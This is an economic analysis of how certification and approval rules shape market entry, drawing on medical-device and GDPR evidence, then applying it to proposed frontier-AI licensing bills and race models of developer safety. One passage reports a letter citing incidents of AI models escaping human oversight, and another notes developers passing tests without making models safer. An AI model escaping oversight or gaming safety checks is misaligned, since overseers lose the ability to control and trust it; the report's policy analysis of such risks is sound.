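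The technology's novelty made little difference to the wait, and unclear procedures seem to have mattered more. In an earlier version of the study, which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, Stern (2014) found that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% after the FDA issued formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it.

Such a wait is hardest on small companies, and Stern found fewer of them among the pioneers. The share of financially constrained companies was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If half of all followers were short of money, between 24% and 38% of pioneers would be. The approval process may not be the only reason, since the first device of its kind is probably expensive to develop anyway. Many small companies still entered later. Publishing clear requirements early would help small pioneers even if the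 FDA demanded just as much evidence.

### Whether approval can help unknown companies

The economic case against strict approval owes much to Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 US drug law, which required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and judged this loss greater than the benefit of fewer useless drugs. Critics objected that the number had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. In 1990 Thomas found that stricter FDA rules had hurt research at small companies far more than at large ones, which also gained from weaker competition. Like the MDR, the 1962 law covered the whole industry at once.

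Daniel Carpenter and colleagues argued the opposite in 2010. Approval gives buyers confidence in products they cannot judge for themselves, so it can increase demand and encourage companies to enter. An unknown company may benefit most, because buyers have no other reason to trust it. Suppose hospitals would pay €400 more for a new company's implant once it had a certificate, but would trust a famous company's implant either way. An MDR product certificate costs €426,105 over five years at the Austrian averages, so the new company would recover the money by selling about 213 implants a year. The famous company would pay the same and gain nothing. But a new company selling 20 implants a year would lose most of that money, so certification can help unknown companies while hurting those with few sales.

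There is good evidence that approval increases demand. Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2026), in *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, studied medicines that doctors could already prescribe off-label for a second disease. When the FDA approved the second use, prescriptions for it rose by 25% within a year, and by more where off-label use had been small. *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size* (2026), by the same three economists, found that the rise came with the approval and not with the start of clinical trials. Doctors seem to have prescribed more because they thought better of the drug, not because approval reduced their paperwork. But these drugs were already on sale, so the research did not test whether approval attracts new companies.

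Rogers's results test Carpenter's argument more directly and count against it. If the loss of trust had outweighed the savings, fewer companies would have entered after the FDA eased its rules. But doctors had used these devices for years and hardly needed a regulator to vouch for them. Trust probably matters more for new and dangerous products, where one bad device can put doctors off all the others.

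The best-known estimate in favour of stricter testing comes from Grennan and Town (2015). *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* estimated a gain from more premarket testing of stents, the high-risk devices that hold arteries open. Testing costs money and delays good stents, but it also helps doctors tell them from bad ones. Such a gain does not depend on more companies entering the market, and it could be worth having even if some left.

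A voluntary certificate might provide much of the same trust. An unknown company could buy one when the extra demand justified the cost, and companies with few sales could go without. Supporters of compulsory certification need a further reason, such as harm to people who never chose the product, or the risk that the failure of one uncertified product would ruin buyers' trust in every company.

### How the EU's privacy law differs from approval

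The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, regulates conduct. A company may launch a website or an app without asking permission, but it must follow rules on personal data, and regulators can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a company that needs premarket certification, the company can start earning at once and decide how much to spend on compliance based on how likely it thinks a fine is.

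Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors that more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of vendor concentration had risen 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose 25%, from 348 to 436. These scores are low, partly because most websites use several vendors at once. The study calculated the index from links between websites and vendors, not from sales.

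Websites reduced their own legal risk by sharing data with fewer companies, and they tended to keep the biggest, so the cost of compliance was not necessarily what hurt the smaller vendors. When a website dropped either Google's advertising platform or a competing one, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. Facebook's share of all links rose from 3.4% to 3.6%, although the proportion of websites using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45%. Among the vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

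By the end of 2018 the index had returned to its earlier level overall but was still 6% higher in advertising. The effect may have worn off because enforcement was weak, since regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. Or the industry's long-term growth may have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, so they put more weight on the first week's figures.

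Traffic also became more unequal across websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites and estimated that the GDPR had reduced weekly visits by 5% after three months and 10% after 18. The smallest websites lost the most, though nearly a quarter of all websites gained. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that the resulting concentration was strongest three to nine months after the law took effect but still present after 18 months.

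App developers reacted more strongly. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. Developers can rarely predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages them from launching apps also prevents some successful ones.

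The GDPR covers any app that processes the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison. Their estimates of the fall may therefore include the effects of anything else that changed in Google's store in mid-2018. Their survey of 650 German developers supports a real but possibly smaller effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether.

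Fewer new products do not necessarily mean less invention. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR. Patents for privacy technology fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality ones increased. These results count against the claim that regulation stops innovation, but like the patent figures for medical devices, they are not evidence about competition.

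### How many newcomers the rules kept out

Rogers measured how much entry rose when a rule became lighter, while Janßen and colleagues measured how much it fell when a rule became stricter. To compare them, we can estimate the share of potential newcomers that each stricter rule kept out. If lighter rules increase entry by 72%, then 172 companies enter for every 100 that entered before. The stricter rule kept out 72 of those 172, or 42%.

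| Stricter rule | Newcomers counted | Share kept out |
|---|---|---|
| US Class III instead of Class II | Companies applying to the FDA | 86% |
| US Class III instead of Class II | Companies filing patents | 62% |
| US Class II instead of Class I, 1990s | Companies filing patents | 42% |
| US Class II instead of Class I, 2015 | Companies filing patents | Almost 50% |
| GDPR instead of earlier privacy rules | Apps | 47% |

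In every case there were fewer newcomers under the stricter rule, which by most measures kept out about 40% to 60% of them. The 86% figure is the least reliable because so few companies had been applying before the move. The evidence also comes from only two regulatory systems, and economists may be more likely to publish results when a rule has a visible effect.

The table assumes that tightening a rule has exactly the opposite effect of relaxing it, which may be wrong. Companies already on the market have experience and customers that a stricter rule does not take away, so competition might suffer less than these figures suggest. Competition might suffer more if those companies also have to recertify everything they sell, as the MDR requires.

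Costs mattered much less under some conditions. Companies with long experience of the FDA submitted new devices fairly readily even under the strict rules. Established companies did not expand significantly into devices that moved to Class I, so the Class II requirements had probably not been holding them back. Most of the increase in vendor concentration after the GDPR disappeared within seven months, while regulators were not enforcing the law against the industry.

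The number of newcomers also doesn't show how concentrated sales are. Rogers counted entrants but not their market shares, and a newcomer may never win many customers. Prices fell after moves to Class I, which suggests that newcomers there put real pressure on established companies. After moves to Class II, the number of newcomers applying to the FDA rose sevenfold without any clear fall in prices. This may mean that the leading companies kept most of their customers, but the evidence is weak because the price data cover only three device types.

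## Which AI developers a certification rule would burden

Approval kept device makers out of the market when it cost a lot relative to what they expected to earn. In AI, that ratio differs greatly between two groups of companies. A handful of frontier developers spend billions of dollars on general-purpose models, and a much larger number of firms build applications on those models. For example, Harvey and Thomson Reuters adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data to make the legal assistants they sell, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025).

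### What certification would cost a frontier developer

Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter loss works out to about $118 million a day. Based on Austrian averages, an MDR product certificate costs €426,105 over five years, or roughly half a million dollars, which is about what OpenAI lost every six minutes that quarter.

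An AI safety assessment would surely cost more than a device certificate. If it occupied 200 specialists full time, at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $100 million a year. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so it was spending about $21 billion a quarter, or $84 billion a year. The specialists would add about 0.1% to that. With losses this large, OpenAI depends on its investors, but it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If investors lost faith, the cost of computing power would bankrupt the company long before the cost of certification could.

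The fee would not do much to keep out new frontier developers either, because other costs already do. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A $500,000 certificate would have added less than 0.5% to that. A newcomer also needs scarce experts and large amounts of data. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) cite earlier research for the claim that the scale of these models limits their development to a few well-resourced companies.

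Delay could cost a developer far more than the certification fee. OpenAI's revenue is about $109 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10%, holding it back for 30 days would cost the company about $326 million in sales, roughly the cost of 650 device certificates. A third of the device makers in the Austrian survey waited more than two years for their certificates, and a frontier model held back that long would be obsolete. Delay also shrinks a developer's lead over its rivals, which may matter more to it than the lost sales.

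Liability could also be expensive, depending on the size of the accident. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), one of several bills on frontier AI, counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A $1 billion judgment would equal about eight days of OpenAI's operating losses, but an accident 100 times as large could ruin the company. Because a company can lose only what it has, the most valuable developers have the most to lose from liability.

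The cost of proving that a model is safe is the hardest to estimate, because nobody yet knows how to prove it. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. Even the richest developer might be unable to satisfy a regulator that insisted on real proof, but certification would cost frontier developers very little if the regulator accepted whatever tests were available. The burden on these developers therefore depends mostly on the standard of proof and the length of the review.

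### Companies that build on other companies' models

The closest evidence for application firms comes from companies whose software is regulated as a medical device. Like most AI applications, such software costs a lot to develop and little to copy. For *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, Svempe (2026) emailed every software manufacturer in the EU device database in April 2025 and received 35 replies, 31 of them from small or medium-sized companies.

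| Effect of the MDR | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extra costs had a significant or severe impact | 31 of 35 | 89% |
| Problems with notified bodies | 20 of the 29 that needed one | 69% |
| Cancelled the launch of a new product | 6 of the 26 that had planned one | 23% |
| Discontinued at least one product | 8 of the 23 that had ever had two or more | 35% |
| Stopped or were stopping EU sales of at least one product still sold elsewhere | 6 of 35 | 17% |
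| Planning or considering closing down | 10 of 35 | 29% |

Svempe describes the six companies in the fifth row as leaving the EU market, but the question was about single products, so some of the companies may still sell other products there. The answer is still useful because the larger surveys did not report whether withdrawn devices were on sale elsewhere.

Only 5% of the companies that Svempe reached replied, and companies in trouble had the most reason to reply. Of those that replied, 29% were thinking of closing, but if none of the others were, the share among all the companies reached would be only 1.5%. The survey is therefore better evidence of how the MDR hurts software companies than of the number affected. The four large companies also complained about costs, so their size did not protect them completely.

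The effect of a certificate on a software company depends heavily on its customers. If nearly all of the price is margin, a company that charges hospitals €20,000 a year needs five hospitals to cover €426,105 over five years, while an app that charges patients €10 a month needs about 710 subscribers. Those subscribers also may not care about the certificate. Only eight of the 35 companies thought certification worthwhile when the buyer was an individual, compared with 21 to 24 when the buyer was a medical professional, institution, government or insurer.

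Svempe suspects that some companies avoid certification by selling their products as wellness tools, which the MDR does not cover. The survey went only to companies with registered medical devices, so it could not count companies that avoided certification this way. Application firms could respond similarly to an AI rule, for example by describing software that ranks job applicants as a tool for organising CVs. The number of certified products would then fall without any product leaving the market.

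The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, will test this on a larger scale. It classes AI used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk, and requires providers to manage risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and run a quality management system. Most providers may assess their own systems instead of getting a certificate from an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

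The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the law estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. A supporting study put the cost of a new quality management system much higher, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Even at the lower figure, that is €550,000 over five years, which a company with only one high-risk system would have to recover from that system alone. These forecasts were all made before the EU agreed on the final text, and the Commission's experience with device certificates suggests that such estimates can easily be several times too high or too low.

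### Which laws and bills require approval

The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, which gives the government no authority to approve or block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review may not be fully voluntary. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about whether it would be voluntary while officials were still writing the rules, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a licensing bill as a formal version of what the administration already does.

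That bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, is the American proposal closest to premarket certification. Like the MDR, it would have independent organisations do the checks. The others listed here range from letting the government block a release to requiring developers to publish documents.

| Law or bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Introduced on 3 December | The developer needs approval before release |
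| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test models against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| FRONTIER Act (US House), revised | Proposed | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | None: developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
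| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None: developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | None: developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

An annual audit doesn't hold up a release, so the three state laws impose costs without much delay. Large developers seem willing to bear that kind of cost. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

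The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, also required audits, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that it left developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The revised version lets the government block such a model. If the government does nothing, the developer can still release it, whereas the MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until the government approves it. A short-staffed agency would therefore cause long delays under the MONITOR Act, much as the shortage of notified bodies delayed European device makers, but hardly any under the FRONTIER Act.

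### How thresholds change who pays

The MDR has no exemption for companies below a certain size, so its fixed costs burden products with few sales the most. The American laws and bills mostly exempt small developers. New York's heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York use revenue only to define a "large frontier developer", whereas an earlier federal draft exempted any developer with gross revenue of $50 million or less.

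According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish reports and disclose incidents. If the company also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, it would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The office of Representative Obernolte, a sponsor of the bill, published a statement arguing that linking the duties to research spending would let smaller companies keep building instead of dealing with red tape.

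Thresholds protect small firms, but the heaviest relative burden does not fall on the largest ones. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | With a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $510 million | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| $40 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The threshold is hardest on companies just above it. They are also the most likely to challenge the leaders, so a threshold could spare start-ups and still make it slightly harder to catch up with OpenAI.

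A company just below the $500 million revenue threshold may decide to stay there. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $25 million more in revenue to pay for $5 million of compliance. It would be better off with $499 million than with any amount between $500 million and about $524 million. Fast-growing companies would pass through this narrow range quickly; OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in a single quarter. The incentive to stay below the threshold would be much stronger if crossing it meant months of delay for every model, because the company would then lose much more than $5 million.

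Computing thresholds are easier to avoid. A developer can train a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, or find a method that gives the same capability with less computing. It could also adapt someone else's model at much lower cost. As methods improve, a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly capable models unless legislators update it.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would have escaped the audits because it lacked the required $50 million in revenue, even though it could be a serious competitor in a race. A threshold based on spending alone would cover that laboratory and still exempt nearly all application firms.

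### Whether large developers want licensing to keep out rivals

Critics of licensing often argue that large developers support it to keep out smaller ones. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. There is support for regulation at the top of the industry. Sam Altman spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate, and Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

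Rogers's study of American devices suggests that knowing how to deal with a regulator is an advantage in itself, so large developers could gain from licensing even if the fee were trivial. The White House may already have given some developers a similar advantage. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House finished the framework for its voluntary reviews on 1 August 2026 and showed it to selected technology companies, but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished.

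A developer that knows the certification criteria can design its tests around them, while its competitors have to guess. This advantage is probably significant, since Stern found that medical device approvals became much faster once the FDA had published what it wanted. Publishing the AI framework would remove the advantage with almost no loss of safety, unless the framework contains details that would help someone cheat the tests.

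The best evidence against the claim that leading developers want strict licensing as a barrier against rivals is that one of them has lobbied for weaker rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

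Hashim saw the draft as a victory for Anthropic's business interests, so large developers may still have been trying to shape the law for their own benefit. But a company that weakens the rules for itself poses a different problem from one that raises its rivals' costs. Stricter standards would counter the weakening but could raise rivals' costs further.

The contents of a proposal are better evidence than its supporters' motives, which nobody can observe. An executive may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also see that licensing would be good for business. A developer that wanted to exclude small rivals would oppose thresholds that exempt them and favour complicated procedures that reward experience. The bills now before Congress come mostly from politicians and, where their thresholds are known, spare small companies, which counts against the simplest version of the capture argument.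 The argument is stronger against the voluntary review, where the government consulted large companies privately.

### Where the comparison with medical devices breaks down

Safety is harder to measure for a general-purpose AI model than for a hip implant, which has a definite job. Researchers can count how many implants fail within ten years, but a general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice or help plan a cyberattack, and nobody has an agreed measure of its overall safety. A developer could therefore pass the available tests without making its model much safer.

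In Burnat and Davidson's model of this danger, an AI vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much it does to prevent harm. Customers will buy the system only if it meets a certification minimum for auditability, and a regulator can punish harm only if it has evidence. The vendor meets the minimum exactly, because greater openness would cost money and expose it to more penalties. It then prevents harm only as far as the risk of punishment makes it worthwhile.

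In one worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and removing the risk completely would be best for society. When switching is very costly for customers and no independent auditor has access, the vendor reduces the chance only to 37%. If switching becomes cheaper, customers watch the system more closely and the chance falls to 27%. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The vendor meets the same minimum standard in all three cases, so a buyer learns very little from the certificate alone. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate the risk of any real product. The model suggests that an auditor's access to the system could matter more than the list of tests the system has to pass.

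Models also change more often than implants, and in the Austrian survey, changes to certified devices account for more than half of manufacturers' applications. Svempe's earlier paper, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (2024), lists limits on updates as one of eight obstacles for medical software. If a frontier developer updated its model six times a year and each update needed a 30-day review, it would spend about 180 days a year waiting. A regulator could exempt minor updates, but it would have to know in advance which ones were harmless. Delaying an update that fixes a security flaw could also make users less safe.

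Certification before sale works even less well for models that anyone can download. The developer may sell nothing from which to recover the cost, and it cannot recall the copies if it later finds a fault. Other people also modify these models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Certifying each at the average price of a device certificate would cost about €64 billion. A rule would therefore have to exempt nearly all derivatives, but if it covered only the original, someone could download that and remove its safeguards.

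Developers might respond by no longer releasing weights, especially if the law held them responsible for what others did with a modified model. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but released Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own apps and a programming interface. Xu and colleagues do not attribute that change to regulation. If certification led more developers to withhold weights, application firms that now adapt free models would have to pay for access. A rule aimed only at the largest developers could therefore raise costs for small firms that it exempted.

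The MDR controls when a device goes on sale, which makes sense because an unsold implant cannot hurt a patient, but an AI model can do harm before its developer sells it. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited incidents in which models had escaped human oversight, and called for more examination of models both before companies use them internally and before they release them. The SAFE AI Act would require such tests and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

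Internal use also changes who bears the burden. A developer waiting for permission to sell a model loses revenue, but it can still use the model to write code and help develop the next one. A large company with other products can afford to wait, but a start-up with a single model may run out of money first. Requiring approval before internal use would take away the large company's advantage during the wait, but it would also make the regulator responsible for the pace of research.

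## How the number of competitors affects risk-taking in a race

If certification is expensive or slow, the AI developers with the least money will probably drop out first. Whether the others then take more care depends on both how many remain and how closely matched they are. Even with few competitors left, a developer may feel unable to test its model for another month if one of them is just behind, whereas it could do so if none were a serious challenger.

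### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. It does so with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

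A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a rival's win is for the team. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so if μ is large, skipping precautions rarely makes up for lower capability. Armstrong and colleagues considered three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. For each case they calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

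### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

Suppose that every team knows all the capabilities. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore not try to overtake as long as

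s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. If its lead is larger than e, it chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity would double its safety to 0.4.

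The average risk is easy to calculate if capabilities lie between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, because safety then equals the lead. If n teams fall at random points between 0 and 1, they divide the range into n + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The average lead is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the expected risk is

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

This gives 67% for two teams, 75% for three and 83% for five. The percentages are so high because the example assumes extreme hostility and that precautions slow teams down a lot. They are not forecasts. A crowded race is more dangerous in this model because the best two teams are likely to be closer together when there are more teams.

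### Which teams leave the race

Armstrong and colleagues compared races that start with different numbers of teams. They did not examine what happens when particular teams leave, which is the question that matters for certification. The table is this report's own calculation from their formula, starting with five teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1.

| Change | Average lead | Expected risk |
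|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 1/6 | 83% |
| The three weakest teams leave | 1/6 | 83% |
| The leader leaves | 1/6 | 83% |
| The runner-up leaves | 1/3 | 67% |
| Three teams leave at random | 1/3 | 67% |
| The leader and the runner-up merge and keep the leader's capability | 1/3 | 67% |
| The runner-up and the third team merge and halve the gap to the leader | 1/12 | 92% |

If the three weakest of five teams leave, the gap between the best two stays the same, and so does the risk. A race that starts with two teams is safer, at 67%, because those two are a random pair and may be far apart, whereas the best two of five are usually close. Losing the leader doesn't reduce the risk on average either, because the second and third teams are typically as close together as the first and second.

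Mergers can reduce or increase the risk. If the leader absorbs its closest rival, it has more room for precautions. But if two challengers combine and catch up, the leader has less room for them, even though the number of teams has fallen from five to four.

In this model, a certification rule that removed only the developers furthest behind would therefore not improve safety, though it could greatly increase market concentration. The developers least able to afford certification would probably be weak ones. But if the rule drove out a laboratory with little revenue that was close behind the leader, the risk would fall.

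### What teams know about each other

The effect of extra teams also depends on what they know. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two races. In the first, capability matters little and enmity is at its maximum (μ = 1, e = 1). In the second, capability matters much more and enmity is lower (μ = 5, e = 0.5).

| Capabilities that teams know | First race, two teams | First race, five teams | Second race, two teams | Second race, five teams |
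|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. When everyone's capability is public, the winner cuts its safety if the runner-up is close, and a close runner-up is more likely with five teams than with two.

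The departure of the three weakest teams leaves the risk unchanged in all three cases, provided the survivors know that the weakest have left. If no team knows its own capability, each survivor's chance of winning rises from one in five to one in two, so it has two and a half times as much to lose from carelessness. But its remaining rival is probably close to it in capability, so a small cut in safety is also two and a half times as likely to turn a loss into a win. These effects cancel out, and the risk stays at 80% in the first race. It would fall to 50% only if the survivors mistook each other for average teams.

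Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information tends to increase the danger, and that complete ignorance is always safest. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revised this conclusion for a race between two states in which luck also matters. A state's chance of winning rises with its lead in performance, at a rate called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52% at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case where the better performer always wins.

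When luck also affects who wins, publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that small leads nearly determine the winner. In their main illustration, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Knowing no one's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as having private information, which means knowing only one's own.

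Cases from the Cold War illustrate both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of the true gap might have prevented some of this buildup. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviets were further along than they had thought, and they hurried to launch a satellite within four months. One case was chosen for each combination of secrecy and distance, so the cases make the mechanism believable but do not test it.

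Weak competitors also matter more when luck plays a larger part. For five equally careful teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, extending the same formula gives the weakest three a combined 48% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, but only 2% at 10. If those three left, the remaining teams could therefore behave differently when progress is unpredictable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take fewer risks in such races anyway, because cutting safety does little to improve their chances.

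*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that secrecy about progress also makes restraint harder to sustain when two firms can respond to each other over time. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

### Races between equally capable developers

The number of developers has a larger effect in models with no laggards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes identical laboratories from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. More of this research leads to an earlier finish and better odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also increases a danger that all the laboratories share.

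| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the other rows follow from it, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages. Going from three laboratories to two makes a large difference, but going from five to four changes nothing because they are already spending as much on capability research as the model allows.

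Much of that difference comes from the model's assumption that the total danger stays the same however many laboratories there are. Each of two laboratories is responsible for half of it, and each of five for a fifth, so a laboratory in a larger field has less reason to worry about its own contribution. In an alternative version of the model, every laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual laboratories may then do less capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one laboratory to five.

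If each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, the risk falls when one leaves the race, even if the others become no more careful. In the scenario with three laboratories, each contributes equally to the 75% chance of catastrophe. If one closed and the others carried on as before, the chance would fall to about 60%. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this benefit because they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Whether a weak AI developer can cause one is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of harm. A model well behind the best might still help with a cyberattack, but it is less likely to escape human control.

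Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. In their model, firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger share of them to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

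The case for fewer competitors also depends on their resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make them safer, because they can work more on both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Certification that drove out some firms but took money and staff from the survivors' other safety work would follow only the first part of this advice.

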